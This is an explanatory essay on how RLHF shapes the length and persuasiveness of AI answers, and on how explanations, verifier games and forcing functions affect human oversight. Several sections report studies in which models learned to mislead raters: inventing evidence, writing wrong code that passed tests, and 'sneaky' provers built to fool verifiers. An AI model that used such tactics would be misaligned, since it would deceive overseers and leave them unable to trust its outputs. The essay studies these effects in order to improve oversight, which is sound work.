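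In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, *R*. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The developer then trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers, penalizing it for deviating too far from how it wrote before.

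RLHF can turn people's slight preference for longer answers into a model's strong tendency to write them. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 55% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices will score the longer one about 0.2 higher, and the language model can gain that 0.2 on every question by writing more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length.

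Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences. On a set where people had compared answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain remained. For conversations, 27% remained, and for technical questions, 53%.

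They also tried rewarding the model only for getting close to a target length. AI judges, used in place of people, preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The length-rewarded answers averaged 118 tokens. When the longest of eight answers from the original model was chosen instead, the average rose to 141 tokens, but the judges preferred those to the model's usual answers only 48% of the time. So rewarding length must have changed something besides the length of the answers.

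### Length bias in 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models don't all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on school maths, where a correct answer can be made much wordier and stay correct. An older model favoured wordy answers, but leading ones sometimes penalised them. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of correcting for length made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall, and more than doubled their failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

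Formatting may now matter more than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and AI judges preferred wordier answers 60.1% of the time and more structured ones 89.5% of the time. Across all the features tested, these models and judges disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from real cases in which people preferred the shorter of two answers. In each case, the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that fails this test overestimates how much people prefer longer answers.

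### Whether training makes people easier to mislead

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. These results don't show whether people are worse at judging the answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had 35 experienced readers judge answers about stories, and ten students judge computer programs. Readers had three minutes per answer, although a typical story takes about 15 minutes to read. Students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table's catch rates are calculated from the published rates at which people accepted wrong outputs.

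| | People's error rate, before → after RLHF | Catch rate, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

After RLHF, the model's outputs were correct about as often as before, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. The model invented more convincing evidence for its answers about the stories and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that students wrote. The students missed the errors despite spending slightly longer on these programs and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

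In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute the result. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. They fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model with a different prompt. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the experiment on people.

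Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the post. They say that many developers cut long texts, and that they themselves hid the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That defence narrows the finding to what can happen when the reward can't depend on whether an answer is right. The experiment is much weaker evidence about RLHF with raters who can check. It is unknown how often the reward in commercial training has the same limitation.

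### The prover-verifier game

If the problem arises because raters can't check answers, one remedy is to reward answers that a limited reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The researchers know the right answers, and training alternates between two phases:

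1. They train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, including ones from earlier rounds.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and train it on the rewards below.

*V* is how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem and role.

| | Solution is right | Solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | +*V* | −*V* |
| Sneaky prover | −*V* | +*V* |

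Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, so the prover must first be convincing. The sneaky prover writes wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier then trains on them, so the same trick stops working. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution the sneaky prover can write (soundness).

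OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1 the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3 it was multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, and every calculation after that was correct. A reader can find the first error by checking the arithmetic, but has to go back to the question to find the second.

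### Readers with 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested the solutions on 75 people, who made 15,983 judgements and had up to 45 seconds for each. About half of the solutions were wrong, so people couldn't do well just by accepting more of them.

Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions longer, because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Eventually the solutions became almost unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging the original model's. Some of the increase may be due to the 45-second limit, which is enough time to read only about 180 words. With the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate from round to round, and ended up judging the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's.

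The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw solutions from each round in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

The game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put final accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone.

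Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the job between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model solves the problem in any way it can, and a "translator" rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game.

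The translator keeps wrong answers as well as right ones, and 43% of this solver's answers are wrong. The translation also doesn't have to reflect how the solver reached its answer. It helps an overseer if it makes an error visible, but does harm if it makes a wrong answer more convincing. Kim and Lee didn't test their translations on people, so nobody knows which happens.

### Measuring error verifiability

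Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure this. They define error verifiability as how well a model's justification lets a reader tell whether its answer is right. A rater first judges the answer alone. A rater who also sees the justification then judges it again, and the score is the average accuracy of these second judgements across four groups of answers:

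- wrong answers that the first judgement missed
- wrong answers that the first judgement caught
- right answers that the first judgement rejected
- right answers that the first judgement accepted

The measure averages the catch rate and the acceptance rate for correct outputs, after splitting each by how hard the answers were to judge without help. Each of the four resulting groups counts equally, however many answers it contains. A rater who accepts everything gets 0 on both groups of incorrect answers and 1 on both groups of correct answers, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect score is 1.

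The raters were mostly AI models. The table shows their results for one small model, Tulu 3.1, on school maths. The first column shows results after training on example answers, and the second shows results after further training on preferences between answers.

| Accuracy with the justification | Example answers | Then preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers missed at first | 71.7% | 60.2% |
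| Wrong answers caught at first | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| Right answers rejected at first | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Right answers accepted at first | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Overall score | 0.854 | 0.823 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences made the justifications for wrong answers more convincing. They report the same stages for two models on four sets of questions. After preference training, raters did worse on wrong answers in 14 of 16 comparisons and better on right answers in 14 of 16, as we would expect if the justifications had become more persuasive. The overall score still rose in six of the eight cases, because the gains on right answers were usually larger than the losses on wrong ones. An average of the two rates can therefore hide a falling catch rate, just as oversight accuracy can.

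Another possible cause is that as a model improves, it gets the easier questions right, so its remaining errors are on harder questions, where they are harder to catch. This could also explain why the most accurate models tended to have low scores. Qwen3 was right on 97.8% of the school maths problems and scored 0.653, while OLMo 2 was right on 75.4% and scored 0.760. Half of Qwen3's score depends on the roughly one answer in 45 that it got wrong. One exception is Llama 4 Maverick on harder maths problems, where it was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of all seven models.

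### What raised the score

The next table shows how each method changed the score across three small models.

| Method | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Rewriting in numbered steps, formal language or simpler language | −0.080 to −0.015 on school maths; mixed elsewhere |
| Making low-confidence answers sound unsure | Usually less than +0.02 |
| Choosing the shortest of five answers | −0.104 to +0.051 |
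| Choosing the longest of five answers | −0.036 to +0.043 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.024 to +0.083 on maths; mixed on factual questions |
| Oracle-rephrase | +0.026 to +0.086 on factual questions |

Neither shorter nor longer answers were reliably easier to judge. On school maths, the rewriting method that cut repetition and filler did worst, even though its instructions were to keep every step.

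The two successful methods add information to the justification. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the answer with other attempts at the same question and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. This works less well for facts, perhaps because a model can't check them by calculation. In oracle-rephrase, a stronger model checks each claim, and a visible note marks any that is false or unverifiable. A developer with such a checker might do better to correct the answer instead, as with the maze route that turned blue after crossing a wall.

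Zhu and colleagues didn't test either method on people. Their human experiment, with 19 students who had passed a screening test, only checked whether AI raters were a fair substitute for human ones. The students judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference of four judgements out of 152. Agreement between the students and the AI raters was moderate.

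### Legible to whom

The reward score in RLHF depends on the question and the answer, but not on the reader. Suppose that novices prefer the longer of two explanations 80% of the time and experts only 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the longer one wins 55% of comparisons, so training pushes the model to write longer explanations for everyone, including the experts, who usually prefer shorter ones.

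In a prover-verifier game, the verifier takes the reader's place, and this can make explanations longer. In OpenAI's example, the original model found the age of Shawna's father in two sentences. After five rounds of training, it took nine, beginning by "calculating" Aliya's age, which the question gives. Most adults would find that redundant, and cognitive load theory predicts that it would slow them down. But Kim and Lee's translations generally got shorter from round to round, so the game doesn't always add words.

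Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to padded nonsense, with repeated promises to "define some useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow. Poorly chosen training settings could have caused both failures. The experiment also varied only the verifier used in training, not the people who read the results.

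None of these studies trained explanations for readers at different levels and then tested them on both novices and experts. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with varying ability as a limitation. Zhu and colleagues come closest, though unintentionally. Their AI raters that had to answer immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw justifications, while the students, who could already judge most answers, gained nothing. But AI raters that could reason first started at 85.0%, about level with the students, and still improved to 90.8%, so a high starting point alone doesn't explain why the students didn't benefit.

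## Fitting the amount of detail to the overseer

Training a model on everyone's preferences produces one style of explanation for everyone, but the interface can still vary how much of it each overseer sees. It could give novices and experts different versions, expand a short answer on request, add detail only in some cases, or remove detail as the overseer improves. Most of the evidence on these options comes from teaching, and some of it applies poorly to oversight.

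### Separate versions for novices and experts

A system that offers two versions of an explanation needs a way to decide who gets which. Asking people is easiest but unreliable, because they are poor judges of their own ability. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Those people would probably choose the expert version.

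Adaptive teaching systems use quick tests. One kind that Kalyuga describes is the first-step test, in which a learner sees a problem briefly and writes the first step towards solving it. Given 3(x + 2) = 21, a beginner might write 3x + 6 = 21, while someone fluent in algebra might go straight to x = 5. Scores on these quick tests correlated with scores on conventional tests at up to 0.92, and the quickest took about a fifth as long.

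In a rapid verification test, the learner sees possible steps and says whether each is right. The scores correlated at 0.71 for motion problems and 0.75 for graphs with what researchers found by watching students solve problems aloud, and the test took less than a third of the time. This kind of test suits oversight well because overseers mostly judge whether steps are right. A hospital could show radiologists a scan for a few seconds, then ask them to judge several statements about it, some of them false.

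A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation between people unexplained, so the test would put some overseers in the wrong group. Researchers have also mostly tried these tests on well-defined subjects such as algebra. A single score can't show that an overseer knows head scans well but has never seen a particular rare disease.

Designers could sort people by motivation instead of knowledge, for example by their "need for cognition", which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. But *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan applications, found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people who scored high and low on it.

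### Detail on request

If overseers can open more detail when they want it, the system doesn't need any information about them. But they have to recognize when they need it, which is hardest for the least knowledgeable overseers.

Kalyuga reports that letting learners control their own instruction has more often harmed learning than helped it, though the findings are inconclusive. In one study, seven- and eight-year-olds who knew little about a topic learned more from linked pages when the software limited where they could go. Those who knew more did equally well either way. In air traffic control training, however, people who chose tasks by preference did as well as people whose tasks the system chose.

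Overseers may also open the wrong details. People's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find errors, as with the plan format for reasoning traces. In Sun's fact-checking experiment, people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more often when deciding, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. The link with explanations was weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation, but it suggests that a "show more" button could give the most persuasive text to the people who already trust the system most.

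As a compromise, the system can offer a few suitable options and let the person choose. Kalyuga describes a pilot study of dietetics training in which learners who shared control in this way scored somewhat higher than those whose tasks the system chose (effect size 0.25) and reported lower cognitive load (0.37). An overseer could choose between a shorter and a longer explanation, both with a link to the evidence.

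### Detail triggered by disagreement or uncertainty

A system could show detail only when the overseer disagrees with the AI. Overseers may read it then, because *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found that people paid more attention to explanations when the AI surprised them. The overseer would have to give the system their own answer first, which takes time.

The larger problem is that a system that shows detail only when the overseer and the AI disagree would show none when both make the same mistake. In the tutoring experiment, tutors working without the AI's label made the same mistake as the AI on about half of its errors, so they would have seen no detail for those.

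Showing more detail when the AI is uncertain requires only a reliable confidence score. Cohen and colleagues' rule for visual puzzles, which kept the student's answer only when the AI was unsure, shows a possible drawback. The rule accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers, while students accepted 75.8%, but it corrected only 31.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while students corrected 37.5%. A confidently wrong answer would trigger no extra detail, and an overseer who has learned that detail signals doubt may check that answer even less.

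### Detail triggered by the overseer's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) varied the amount of detail according to how much people trusted the AI. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Both groups got advice from a simulated AI that was right 64–71% of the time. After each of 30 decisions, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

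Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected its correct diagnosis 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was 4 or below, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

Showing supporting reasons when trust was low reduced underreliance by 13–31%, and showing opposing reasons when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Showing supporting reasons every time made doctors less accurate. These results suggest that the timing of an explanation can matter as much as its length.

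These results have some limitations. Each group had only 20 or 30 people. People who saw supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may have caused part of the benefit. And because an explanation can change a person's trust in later decisions, the moments of low trust may not have been comparable across groups.

The method would also be hard to use in practice. Overseers rarely learn straight away whether the AI was right, and few would rate their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but couldn't do so accurately enough.

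### Support withdrawn as competence grows

Teachers often start with full solutions and leave out more steps as students improve. Kalyuga and Sweller built an algebra tutorial that did this. Students took a quick test at the end of each stage and either moved to problems with fewer worked steps or repeated the stage. They gained more knowledge than students whose lessons didn't adapt to them, with an effect size of 0.46. When the tutorial also accounted for how difficult students found the tasks, the effect size was 0.55.

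To do this for overseers, a system would need to keep measuring their competence. A tutorial can measure competence because it comes with the answer to every problem, but an oversight system usually has no record of which outputs are wrong. An overseer who has stopped checking will agree quickly and consistently with an AI that is usually right, so they could look fluent. The system would then reduce the detail for someone who needs a reason to start checking again.

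A student eventually has to manage without the explanation, but an overseer never does, and even an expert may need it to notice the AI's mistakes. It therefore makes most sense to remove text that teaches background, such as what a bleed usually looks like, and least sense to remove the description of what the AI found in this case.

### Making the overseer think first

Unlike these methods, which all change what the overseer sees, cognitive forcing functions change what the overseer has to do. They interrupt a quick decision to make people think, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause.

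Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

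The researchers compared three forcing designs with two designs that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the first forcing design, people chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
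| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust (out of 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Complexity (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people's accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

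The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another. This is slightly surprising, since choosing first takes much more work than clicking a button. But it fits the skin disease experiments, where judging the photograph before seeing the AI's help made almost no difference to final accuracy.

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than explanations shown immediately, but the differences in trust and preference weren't significant. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks.

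The researchers report that, when the AI was wrong, forcing gave people with a high need for cognition more help in choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. For choosing the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%).

### Newer tests of forcing

Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection on the AI's explanations reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing devices failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who looks longer at a photo of a meal may spot the rice that the AI missed, but thinking harder about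 a patient's file may not help them predict what the patient will do.

Hiding part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but *AI Watchdog* notes that complete ones worked better. The verification cost model would predict this, because a path with pieces missing is hard to check.

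A system can also show an explanation without the answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), some participants had to work out which decision an explanation supported. The study does not establish how well this works when the AI is wrong, which is what matters most for oversight.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on longer AI outputs. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify what the plan assumed, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

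People who looked for assumptions overrelied significantly less than those who considered changes (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, so asking about assumptions may reduce overreliance, asking about changes may increase it, or both.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite order and put the group that looked for assumptions last. It also found higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, where the raw figures show lower accuracy. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong answers as right. In that case, the group that looked for assumptions would have done better than the group given no questions (p = 0.002), but confirming this would require checking the data.

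People rated both kinds of question together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Overall cognitive load didn't differ between the groups. In interviews with 12 other people, six preferred looking for assumptions, four preferred considering changes, and one preferred no questions.

Some measures take almost no time per case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people in a medical experiment how often the AI was wrong, and found that stressing its risk of error worked better than stressing its accuracy. Paying people for accuracy can also help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% with it. Payment raised the 1% to 7% and made people more likely to override the advice. But a warning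 or a bonus could work just by making people more suspicious of everything, so a test should also count false alarms.

### The time budget

Thinking and reading both take time, and an overseer with a queue has to take it from other cases. Let *t* be the minutes spent on each item, *q* the share of outputs that are wrong, and *c* the catch rate. Then

errors caught per hour = (60/t)·q·c

As an invented example, suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time. With short explanations, an overseer takes two minutes per item and catches half the errors. With long ones, the overseer takes four minutes and catches 70%.

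| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed per hour | 30 | 15 |
| Errors caught per hour | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Hours to review 120 items | 4 | 8 |
| Errors caught in 120 items, out of 12 | 6 | 8.4 |

If there are always more items than the overseer can review, they catch more errors with short explanations. With long explanations, at four minutes per item, they would have to catch every error in the items they review to match that. If the overseer must review all 120 items and has eight hours, they catch more errors with long explanations. The error rate *q* affects how many errors the overseer catches with each version, but not which version helps them catch more.

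With six hours for the 120 items, the overseer could read long explanations for half of them and short ones for the rest. If the halves were chosen at random, the overseer would catch 4.2 + 3 = 7.2 errors. If the AI's confidence scores could instead identify 60 items with a 15% error rate, leaving the other 60 with a 5% rate, using the long explanations for the first group would catch 6.3 + 1.5 = 7.8 errors. This is the best case for detail triggered by uncertainty, and it depends on the scores being informative.

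By the same formula, adding a forced 30-second pause to a two-minute review cuts the number of items reviewed per hour from 30 to 24, so the catch rate has to rise from 50% to 62.5% to catch as many errors per hour. The number of items would fall by less if overseers spent the pause studying the case, because the pause would then replace some of the review time.

Experiments can underestimate *t*. Marusich and colleagues found that people took longest to respond after the most extreme narratives, but the study measured response time only from when the whole text had appeared, when people could already have read most of it. The formula also assumes that overseers work at the same rate all day and leaves out false alarms.

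### Choosing a length

None of these studies can tell a hospital how long its explanations should be, because the answer depends on its own staff, cases and AI system. The hospital could find out by running an experiment during ordinary work:

1. Test each overseer on typical cases without AI, and group them by score instead of job title. A rapid verification test would do if its scores match those on a longer test.
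2. Within each group, randomly assign each case an amount of detail, such as the prediction alone, a short explanation or a long one. Keep the AI's answer the same across versions.
3. Plant outputs that are known to be wrong, with explanations that the AI wrote in the usual way, and make sure that none can affect a patient. Keep them rare enough that overseers don't become unusually suspicious.
4. Measure the share of correct outputs that overseers accept (*f*), the catch rate (*c*) and the time per item (*t*) for each group and version.
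5. Put a cost on each missed error, each false alarm and each minute, then choose the version with the lowest total cost for each group.

Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70% takes roughly 90 independent judgements of wrong outputs per version in each group, at the usual levels of significance and power. If one case in ten contains a planted error, each group needs about 900 cases per version. Detecting smaller differences takes many more. If the groups don't clearly differ, one version for everyone is simpler and probably just as good.

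For the last step, it helps to express every cost in minutes of an overseer's time. If a missed error costs *M* minutes and a false alarm costs *F*, the average cost per item is

t + q·(1 − c)·M + (1 − q)·(1 − f)·F

In the example, overseers might accept 95% of correct outputs with the short explanation and 90% with the long one, which gives them more to object to. If a false alarm wastes 10 minutes and a missed error is as bad as losing *M* minutes, the average loss per item is 2.45 + 0.05*M* minutes with the short explanation and 4.9 + 0.03*M* minutes with the long one. The long explanation is then better only if a missed error is worse than losing 122.5 minutes. A missed bleed clearly is, but a clumsy sentence in a draft letter isn't, so the same overseer may need long explanations for one task and short ones for another.
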